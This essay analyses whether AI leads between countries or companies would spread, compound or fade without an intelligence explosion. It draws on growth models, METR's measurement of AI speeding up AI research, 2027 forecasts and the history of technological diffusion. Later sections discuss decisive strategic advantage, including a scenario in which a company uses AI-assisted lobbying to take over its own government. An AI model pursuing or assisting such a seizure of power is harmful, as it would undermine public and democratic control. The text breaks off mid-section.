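# Economic competition over AI without an intelligence explosion: how leads spread, compound or fade

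## What would AI progress without an intelligence explosion look like, and is it still plausible?

Economic competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is the rivalry between countries, blocs and companies to build the best AI systems, use them most widely and own the hardware they run on. For example, one of two similarly sized blocs might have AI systems that the other will need nine months to match. Ten years later, the follower may have caught up by copying, hiring and investing. It may still be nine months behind and somewhat poorer as a result. Or the leader may have invested its early AI income in chips and power plants, reinvested the returns, and grown its economy to many times the size of the follower's.

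Two processes affect that gap. Diffusion, the spread of a technology or the knowledge behind it to those who lack it, tends to close the gap. Capital accumulation, the growth in the stock of machines, buildings, chips and robots through saving and reinvestment, can widen it because the richer side has more to reinvest. How much either process matters depends on deployment, the extent to which AI does productive work across an economy. Deployment differs from capability, since a bloc can own the best model in the world and have few firms that use it.

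It takes time for customers to sign contracts, firms to reorganise and builders to put up data centres. An intelligence explosion is a runaway loop in which better AI speeds up AI research enough that progress keeps accelerating, and it would outpace these changes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes years of advances arriving within months or less. A gradual takeoff is a transition to very capable AI without such a loop, though it may still be fast by historical standards.

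In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological and general superiority sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, introduced an economic counterpart. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead, so that, barring a large outside shock, nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in the time that matters. Bostrom's term depends on how far ahead someone is, judged by what they could do to everyone else, whereas a bloc can hold a decisive economic advantage while its lead is still modest, provided the feedbacks are already running, and without any wish to dominate. Sytsma wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically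 useful tasks that people can do. The definition in OpenAI's charter is slightly less demanding, covering systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work".

### Slow, fast and runaway

Progress without an explosion need not be slow. The view at the slow end is that AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology, one that spreads nearly everywhere but takes a long time to do so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made that case in 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint project, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

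The reasoning rests on dividing technical change into three stages, which Narayanan and Kapoor call invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates them with law firms. Training a better language model is invention, building it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion, which is the slow part. On their account, most of what generative AI has produced so far is invention. A laboratory that releases a better model every few months therefore speeds up only the first stage, and the economy changes little until the other two are complete.

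Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes much faster progress that still involves no explosion. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reports him as saying that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Growth would be continuous, and the many firms and countries contributing to it would trade and steal technology much as they always have. But thirty years of industrial change would take between four months and three years, which is why Kokotajlo thought even a short lead might be decisive.

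In an intelligence explosion, the growth rate keeps rising of its own accord. If AI doubled the pace of AI research and the pace then stayed at its new level, the change would be large but would not be an explosion. The distinction matters for competition because diffusion and investment still have time to affect who leads in the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and some time in Christiano's. In an explosion, events inside one company's data centres could settle the contest first. In Sytsma's modelling, an explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary, so the economics of leads is worth working out even for someone who expects no explosion.

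### What a runaway loop needs

Research output must rise faster than ideas get harder to find. Economists of innovation have a standard equation for this, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI technology, $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it improves, $R$ is research output and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly progress gets harder as $A$ rises. The easy ideas are found first, so each further percentage gain in $A$ takes more research than the last.

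Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research output per chip grows in proportion to $A^{\eta}$. Substituting that for $R$ makes the percentage growth rate of $A$ proportional to $A^{\lambda\eta-\beta}$. If $\lambda\eta$ is larger than $\beta$, growth keeps accelerating as the technology improves. If it is smaller, growth slows, because research gets harder faster than the extra research output can offset. The ratio $\lambda\eta/\beta$ is called the returns to research effort, or $r$, and the threshold is $r = 1$. Above it, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the supply of automated research labour.

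Chan and colleagues take their values for $r$ from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would then take five weeks. That would be an intelligence explosion. But the calculation starts only once AI has taken over all of AI research, and it is a strong assumption that nothing else would slow progress.

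A shortage of computing power may prevent an intelligence explosion. A laboratory needs chips both to run its automated researchers and to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the prospect of an explosion depends heavily on whether research labour can replace experiments. If it can, an explosion looks at least possible. If it cannot, a shortage of experiments limits research output however many AI researchers a laboratory adds. An explosion would then require each advance to make the next one so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Nobody has the data to tell whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs or whether researchers could learn to extrapolate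 from small ones.

Tasks that resist automation are another obstacle, and Tadepalli's main contribution is a separate condition for overcoming them. Research tasks complement each other, so brilliant code is of limited use if nobody can choose the next experiment. Under his assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, AI that can do half of all research tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power, because people still have to do the other half. For an explosion, progress must therefore both make automated work cheaper and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share is $A^{-\mu}$ and the ease of substitution between tasks is $\sigma$, he finds that an explosion needs both $\lambda\eta > \beta$ and $\lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$, so fast progress on one requirement cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

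Tadepalli then estimates both. For the shrinking of the human share, he uses the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled every four to seven months, which gives a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both point estimates are above 1, the second only barely, but both intervals extend below 1, so either condition could fail. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random, an explosion followed in 49% of draws. The share was zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

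The 49% is incomplete because Tadepalli's model covers the chips that run automated researchers but not the chips used for experiments and training. Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck could therefore still stop an explosion that his model allows. The model also holds the stock of hardware fixed, on the grounds that factories respond too slowly to contribute to an explosion.

Physical delays slow progress further. A large training run can take three months or more, and new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Data can also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. Laboratories avoid some of these limits by improving existing models after their main training, and by having models learn from their own attempts once these have been checked. Learning from checked attempts works well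 in mathematics and coding, but less clearly in biology.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Most of the argument above predates the best evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a single company. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

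Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

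Outsiders have to take a good deal of this on trust. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Most of what remains concerns tasks with clear right answers. Still, the evidence points in the same direction as the other figures. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own count of its research and development work. In March 2026, AI completed 1% of that work while people supervised it only in broad terms, and by August the share had reached 26%. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

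Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall AI progress implies much more than a doubling of what researchers get done. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows at its old pace, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must increase by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. The figure today should be higher, perhaps ten times, because months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated the increase in labour at about twelve times. If such gains compound, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

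### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", drew the boldest conclusion. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think this milestone is likely to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

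From METR's estimate, they derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. If progress continues at its recent rate without accelerating further, they forecast the second half of 2027. Extrapolating from what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, which includes the feedback from automation, gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated paths that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

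That last date deserves the least weight. Before the METR assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. Forecasting from only the rare paths that fit is sound if the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. If the structure is wrong, those paths may be poor guides, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not establish where the model had failed. The straight-line forecasts are more robust because they require less theory, but they too depend on one company's redacted numbers.

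A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not by itself amount to an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds strong evidence that AI will soon take over AI research, but thinks that whether progress then keeps accelerating "could still go either way". That depends on a chain in which better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but he has only slightly revised his view of the second, which also depends on experiments. A twofold speed-up is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips, but it cannot test the milder view that chips cap the gain at several times today's pace.

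### The sceptics' reply

Tadepalli, whose model gave the even odds, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but has since grown more doubtful. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions how much of the speed-up people should credit to AI. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but did not rule out experiment compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In one model he cites, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would by itself produce a gain of 1.24 times.

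Tadepalli also distrusts the staff polls, which consisted of emoji reactions on Slack. They reported a twelvefold gain, but even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep current frontier models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a gain of about 1.3 times. This is probably too low, because the question measures only the improvement since GPT-5.2, which was already helpful, and he accepts that the true figure is higher. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 12 shows that this central quantity is very uncertain.

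AI that excels at AI research also might not excel at everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, while people who expect slower progress mostly doubt the step from there to excelling at everything, because it needs data from fields where feedback is scarce. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously, concede that even superhuman systems would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators.

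Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, goes further and calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. Part of his case, written in September, was that the data showed no acceleration, and the assessment at Anthropic has since badly weakened that part. His point about diminishing returns stands, since a laboratory may be working faster while each further advance gets harder.

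As of December 2026, a gradual takeoff is about as likely as not, and nobody has good grounds for much more confidence either way. Tadepalli's 49% is the closest thing to a calculated probability of an explosion. It leaves out the shortage of experiments, which would lower it, and it was published nine days before METR's findings, which should raise it somewhat. For research, the slow version of the premise is less plausible than the fast one, because progress at a leading laboratory does seem to have sped up, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. We can infer little from this about how long law firms, factories and ministries will take to adopt the results. That adoption is the main thing Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. The forecasts for 2027 specify dates, so they can be checked, and a year of measurements of efficiency and experiment compute could change the odds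 substantially.

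## Why did earlier technological leads fade, and when did they last?

Commanding technological leads have so far always eroded, as Sytsma notes, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors, but they did so at very different speeds. Britain stayed ahead of the United States in output per worker until the 1890s and ahead of Germany until the 1960s, while most of Asia and Africa fell further behind all three for more than a century. People who expect leads in AI to fade are relying on the cases where followers caught up and overlooking those where they fell further behind.

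### Why leads tend to erode

Copying a technology costs less than inventing it, because an inventor also pays for the failures, while a follower already knows that the technology works and can buy an example and take it apart. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) builds a growth model on this difference in cost. In the model, discoveries in the leading economies set the world's long-run growth rate, and followers catch up because copying is cheaper. But copying tends to get more expensive as a follower proceeds, presumably because followers copy the easiest things first, so the follower's growth slows as it approaches the leader.

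Knowledge also spreads through people and machines. British law forbade skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left anyway for the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machinery there largely from memory.

Followers can also skip old equipment. A country with few telephone lines can go straight to mobile networks. Where every house is already wired, the country has less to gain from the change, and the established telephone company has reasons to delay it.

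Finally, capital earns more where it is scarce. A second loom adds a lot of cloth when ten weavers share one, but a third loom adds almost nothing for a weaver who already has two. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and the standard theory of convergence depends on it. Investment therefore tends to earn more in the poorer economy, whose stock of machines grows faster in proportion.

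### How fast a gap closes

The theory starts from a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make:

$$y = A k^{\alpha}$$

Here $y$ is output per worker and $k$ is capital per worker, both adjusted for the steady improvement of technology. $A$ stands for the level of technique, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, doubling the capital less than doubles the output. Two economies that share the same technology and saving habits end up at the same level of income, and the poorer one grows faster on the way. If $G$ is the logarithm of the ratio between their incomes, then approximately

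$$G(t) = G(0)\,e^{-\beta t}$$

so the gap closes by a fixed percentage $\beta$ each year and halves every $\ln 2/\beta$ years.

In *Convergence*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992) used the incomes of American states since 1840 to estimate the convergence rate, $\beta$, at about 2% a year, which means the gap in log income halves about every 35 years. At that rate, a follower that starts with half the leader's income per head has 71% of it after 35 years and still only 84% after 70.

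The speed of catch-up depends heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.35, which suits capital made up only of machines and buildings, the model predicts a half-life of five and a half years, far shorter than any in the data. Barro and Sala-i-Martin could match the data only by counting education and skills as capital, which raises $\alpha$ to around 0.8 and the half-life to 27 years. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the half-life goes to infinity because diminishing returns, which drive catch-up in this model, disappear.

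The 2% rate does not hold for every method or period. McQuinn and Whelan, in *Conditional Convergence Revisited*, used the ratio of capital to output and found a rate of about 7% a year, for a half-life of ten years. For the American states, the basic estimate is zero or negative in the 1920s and the 1980s, and convergence appears only after adjusting for each state's mix of industries.

Unlike countries, American states also share a currency, a legal system and a labour market. For countries, the theory predicts only that each economy approaches its own long-run level, which depends on its policies and institutions as well as its savings. Economists call this conditional convergence. A poor country with bad institutions may already be close to its own level and have no catching up left to do. De Long describes the resulting puzzle, in which economies seem to approach their own growth paths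 at about 2% a year while the spread between rich and poor countries persists or grows. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* partly explains this with strong evidence that technology spreads but that productivity gaps remain even in the long run because of differences in geography and institutions.

### The Great Divergence

In 1820 the richest countries were about five times as wealthy per head as the poorest. By 1950 they were more than thirty times as wealthy, according to *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014). Historians call this the Great Divergence. It happened even though steam engines, spinning machines and railways were publicly known for most of that time.

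A history textbook page, Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, gives these percentages of world manufacturing output:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

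Britain's share rose twelvefold in 130 years and then started to fall. In another series, for industrial production, reproduced by Fordham University, Britain's share fell from 31.8% in 1870 to 14.0% in 1913, while the United States' share rose from 23.3% to 35.8%. The series differ on how high Britain's share climbed, but in both the United States had passed Britain before the First World War. Neither covers farming or services, so Britain's share of total world output was smaller.

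Output per worker is a better measure of a technological lead than share of output, which also grows with population. *Openness And Britain's Productivity Performance, 1870-1990* (Broadberry, 2001) compares output per worker in Britain, the United States and Germany. In 1870 American workers produced about 90% as much as British workers, and they moved ahead in the 1890s. German workers produced about 60% as much as British workers in 1871 and still only 75% on the eve of the First World War. They moved ahead in the mid-1960s. The date when the United States overtook Britain is less certain. *Changing economic leadership* (Frankema, Woltjer and Smits) puts it earlier than the conventional figures do, and some economic historians doubt that Britain was ever ahead of the United States.

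Germany and the United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and by improving their services. In 1870, farming accounted for about half of all jobs in both countries, and it produced much less per worker than industry or services. British and German manufacturing had broadly similar productivity from 1871 to 1938, according to Broadberry and Burhop, in *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II*. German factories had therefore caught up by 1871, but the German economy as a whole took another ninety years. Broadberry (1997), in *Anglo-German productivity differences 1870–1990*, uses this pattern to question the common view that technology transfer in manufacturing drives convergence.

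Investment also mattered, as American workers first overtook British workers because they had more capital to work with. Broadberry also calculates total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital combined. On that measure, the United States did not pass Britain until between the world wars, decades after it had done so in output per worker.

### First adoption and intensity of use

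Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled two centuries of data on how technologies spread. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) followed 25 of those technologies, from mechanical spindles to the internet, across 139 countries. They estimated an adoption lag and an intensity of use for each technology in each country. The adoption lag is the number of years between the invention and its arrival in the country. The intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology compared with Western countries, after allowing for differences in income and a late start. On a chart of use over time, a longer lag moves the curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down.

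Over time, poorer countries got new technologies sooner but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. Average adoption lags fell from 130 years for spindles to 47 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet, and they fell faster outside the West. The fitted trend implies that non-Western countries adopted a technology invented in 1820 42.5 years after Western ones, but one invented in 1983 only about three years after. Comin (2016) calls the convergence dramatic, with mobile phones and the internet reaching rich and developing countries within very few years. Yet intensity of use outside the West fell from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to roughly 24% for one invented in 1983.

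That 24% is a rough estimate, because the year of invention explains only about a tenth of the variation in intensity outside the West. Comin and Mestieri also considered a single drop around 1860 instead of a steady decline, but the steady decline fits better. The direction of the trend held in all their robustness checks.

Comin and Mestieri then put both trends into a growth model. In the model, the income gap between Western and other countries grows by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. The actual factor was 3.9, so adoption patterns account for about three quarters of it. Late adoption and less intensive use contributed about equally in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, shrinking lags would have made incomes converge, and only the divergence in intensity of use prevented this. When they held intensity at its starting level, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same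 as in 1820.

The model does not explain why use diverged. Comin and Mestieri allow for many reasons, including a shortage of credit, interest groups that block a technology, and missing complements, such as roads for cars. But if their arithmetic is right, a follower can eliminate nearly all of its delay in getting a technology and still grow poorer relative to the leader.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

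Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies a similar distinction to the great powers. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that economic leadership passes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy fastest, regardless of who invented it. A general-purpose technology has uses nearly everywhere, keeps improving and combines well with other advances. Ding argues against the "leading sector" theory that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains four reviews discussing his argument and a reply from Ding.

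Ding argues that Britain pulled ahead in the First Industrial Revolution because mechanisation spread across many trades. Trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, and mechanics' institutes taught working people in the evenings. In the Second Industrial Revolution, Germany had the leading chemists and chemical industry, but the United States took the productivity lead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the Third Industrial Revolution, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics. On the leading-sector theory, Japan should then have overtaken the United States, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

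The common factor in these cases is a broad supply of ordinary engineers. Ding uses "skill infrastructure" to mean the education and training systems that widen the pool of people able to apply a technology in firms that did not invent it. These systems changed over time, from evening lectures to computer science degrees. On this theory, a country with a few brilliant laboratories but too few engineers elsewhere will invent things that others profit from. Ding also compares software skills and computerisation statistically across many countries. He concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, and that the US government worries too much about cutting-edge innovations leaking out.

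David Kang, an international relations scholar, objects to the Japanese case. He argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had about a third as many people (in fact it had about half as many), and that complacency and unreformed institutions then held it back. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its income per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%, whereas China's total output is now around 65%. This answers the claim that Japan never had a chance, but it does not show that slow diffusion, rather than the institutions Kang blames, stopped Japan.

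Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, finds Ding's history persuasive but thinks his theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can say in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding points to research that counts how many kinds of patents mention a technology, but this is a partial answer at best. Drezner adds that the theory leaves out politics. Some people lose when a technology spreads, and governments rarely plan for benefits that are decades away. Ding accepts that the theory needs more work on politics, and suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to new demands for skills.

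The political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a problem of circularity that seems more serious to me than either of these.

Ding does not specify beforehand which training systems will work, so he risks calling a system effective just because the technology spread. His book also looks mainly at domestic institutions, while diffusion depends on foreign suppliers, standards and governments that may block it. Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, welcomes the book's focus on use over invention, a familiar theme in his field. But he asks who decides what counts as successful uptake, since technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven and easily overstated.

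Broadberry's sector figures only partly support Ding's argument. Germany matched Britain in manufacturing by 1871 but stayed behind overall for most of a century, which fits the claim that strength in a few industries is not enough. But American industry did not gain on British industry after the late nineteenth century, and industry is where one would first look for the effects of machine tools. Ding's claim is fairly modest. In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, he said his book does not fully explain Britain's rise but examines how technology enabled it, if technology was what drove it.

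### What carries over to AI

A trained AI model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and customers abroad can often use it over the internet on the day it is released. Adoption lags had already fallen to a few years for the internet, so they should be even shorter for AI. Methods also spread quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the leading American models despite export controls, because it used less computing power more efficiently. Sytsma cautions that such efficiency gains can close a gap in capability without closing the gap in deployment, and that they certainly do not close the gap in infrastructure.

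Chips are more like looms, because each can do only so much work at a time, the factories that make them are slow to build, and governments can block shipments more easily than the spread of ideas. A country with an excellent model but few chips can run it for only a fraction of its firms, unless it rents capacity. If AI repeats the pattern that Comin and Mestieri found, the lasting gap between countries will be in how intensively they use it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, from January 2026, raises the possibility of a second Great Divergence but doesn't conclude whether one will happen.

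The historical record cannot settle that question, partly because people did most of the work throughout. Capital runs into diminishing returns when there are too few workers to use it. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, $\alpha$ would approach 1 and the half-life in Barro and Sala-i-Martin's formula would approach infinity. Ding's mechanism also depends on people. An AI that supplies engineering skill might let a country spread the technology without first training a generation of engineers. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and might drive its own diffusion. Growth was also slow. Income per head in the leading economies rose by at most about 2% a year over the long run, so a three-year delay cost a follower only about 6% of its income.

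Whether a lead lasts also depends on the follower. India came under British rule and could not choose its own industrial policy. China today has engineers, factories and a government determined to catch up, which makes it much more like Germany or the United States in 1870. Those two countries are better precedents for the rivalry between the United States and China, and they suggest eventual catch-up. For countries with few chips and little capital, the Great Divergence is a closer precedent. Even the American case is only partly reassuring for a country that leads in technique, because the United States passed Britain with more capital per worker well before it used its labour and capital more efficiently.

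## What does being a few months or years behind cost when growth speeds up?

Suppose two economies follow the same path and one of them is $L$ years late. If both grow at the rate $g$, the ratio of their outputs is

$$\frac{Y_{\text{leader}}}{Y_{\text{follower}}} = e^{gL}$$

A three-year delay, which leaves the leader only about 6% ahead at 2% growth, leaves it with about two and a half times the follower's output at 30% growth. For other delays, the leader's output as a multiple of the follower's is:

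| Delay | 2% growth | 18% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| 3 years | 1.06 | 1.72 | 2.46 |
| 10 years | 1.22 | 6.05 | 20.1 |

In all of these cases the follower still gets richer, because it has whatever the leader had $L$ years ago, and at 30% growth that improves quickly. It loses only relative position, which matters more between rivals than to the follower's residents.

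If the follower stays exactly $L$ years behind, the ratio between leader and follower is constant while growth is steady. Its logarithm equals the leader's total growth over the last $L$ years, so the ratio rises while growth is speeding up and falls again once growth slows. It would rise every year only under superexponential growth, where the growth rate itself keeps rising.

The formula takes the delay as given. Most of the disagreement is about whether a delay would hold while everything else was speeding up.

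### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo asked how long a lead has to be before it is decisive. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, Germany in 1939 would have beaten everyone in 1910, and the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He argued that if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough.

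Under this conjecture, the product $gL$ in the formula stays constant. A lead of thirty years at 2% growth, three years at 20% or about four months at 200% gives the leader 1.8 times the follower's output. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* similarly suggests that having double a rival's output could amount to 30 years of technological advantage. But output is a poor measure of the advantage Kokotajlo had in mind. Germany would have won because its aircraft and tanks had no counterpart in 1910, and 1.8 times as many 1910 weapons would not have been enough to defeat the world.

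Kokotajlo then argued that a project could stay that far ahead. In his toy model, projects discover ideas and either publish or hoard them. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to use and pulls further ahead, even though the rest of the world combined discovers more. Hoarded ideas can leak, but he saw no reason for leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. A leader also wouldn't have to sell its ideas to survive, because investors will fund an AI company through years of losses.

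He gave little weight to Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery at home, because a whole economy leaks far more than a single company does. He also doubted that followers could defeat a leader by pooling their research, since AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in a gradual takeoff at 30% or more, though he described the case as an argument by analogy.

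### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is "decisive strategic advantage"), he explains that he had confused two measures of a lead. One is the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. The other is how long the follower will take to have as many ideas as the leader has today.

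Suppose first that every project hoards all its ideas and discovers new ones at a rate proportional to the number it already has. The leader starts with more ideas, so it adds more, and its lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they pick up speed, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

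Suppose the leader makes only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public discoveries, which the follower can also use. Most of the acceleration then benefits both equally. The technology gap between them grows slightly, but the follower needs much less time to reach the leader's current level.

In a made-up example, the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so it is three years behind. Shared progress then raises the follower's pace to 1,000 ideas a year, while the leader's advantage grows to 400 ideas. The follower is now less than five months behind. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that the follower lacks. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

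The formula for output leads to the same conclusion. If growth in this example rises from 2% to 20% while the delay falls from three years to 0.4, the leader's advantage in output grows from 6% to 8%. Each month of delay puts the follower ten times as far behind as before, but the delay is much shorter.

Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a gradual takeoff, and that leads of that length are fairly common in technology. But he no longer thinks such a lead would easily last through the acceleration. When a reader suggested that the original's core claim was intact, he replied that the correction led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", at least to the extent that many different groups contribute to progress.

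The most important number is therefore the leader's own share of progress, which nobody has measured. The 90% figure was chosen for illustration. Kokotajlo guesses that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage. Companies also have some control over this share, because they can hoard information. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are a small example.

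Another reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas, which would make the shrinking lead in time matter less. Kokotajlo conceded that his model was rough and that a better one would tie power directly to ideas. Measured by the lead in ideas, the leader's position improves slightly in the 90% case. A toy model can't settle whether 400 secret ideas are worth more than 300 once both sides have thousands in common, because that depends on what the ideas are.

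Countries are better placed than companies to keep a lead. Paul Christiano, whose slogan about a faster Industrial Revolution prompted the original argument, told Kokotajlo that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated, but doubted that smaller entities such as corporations could pull ahead in the same way. This fits the corrected model, because a large country may contain many laboratories, and knowledge they all share can still be secret from a foreign rival. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He pictured a company using AI-assisted lobbying and activism to take over its own government, which would give it a country's lead without a war.

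### When the leader stops

A lead in time can also mean two different things. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stand still before the follower drew level. The follower's capability, $F_B$, rises through its own research and by copying from the leader, whose capability is $F$:

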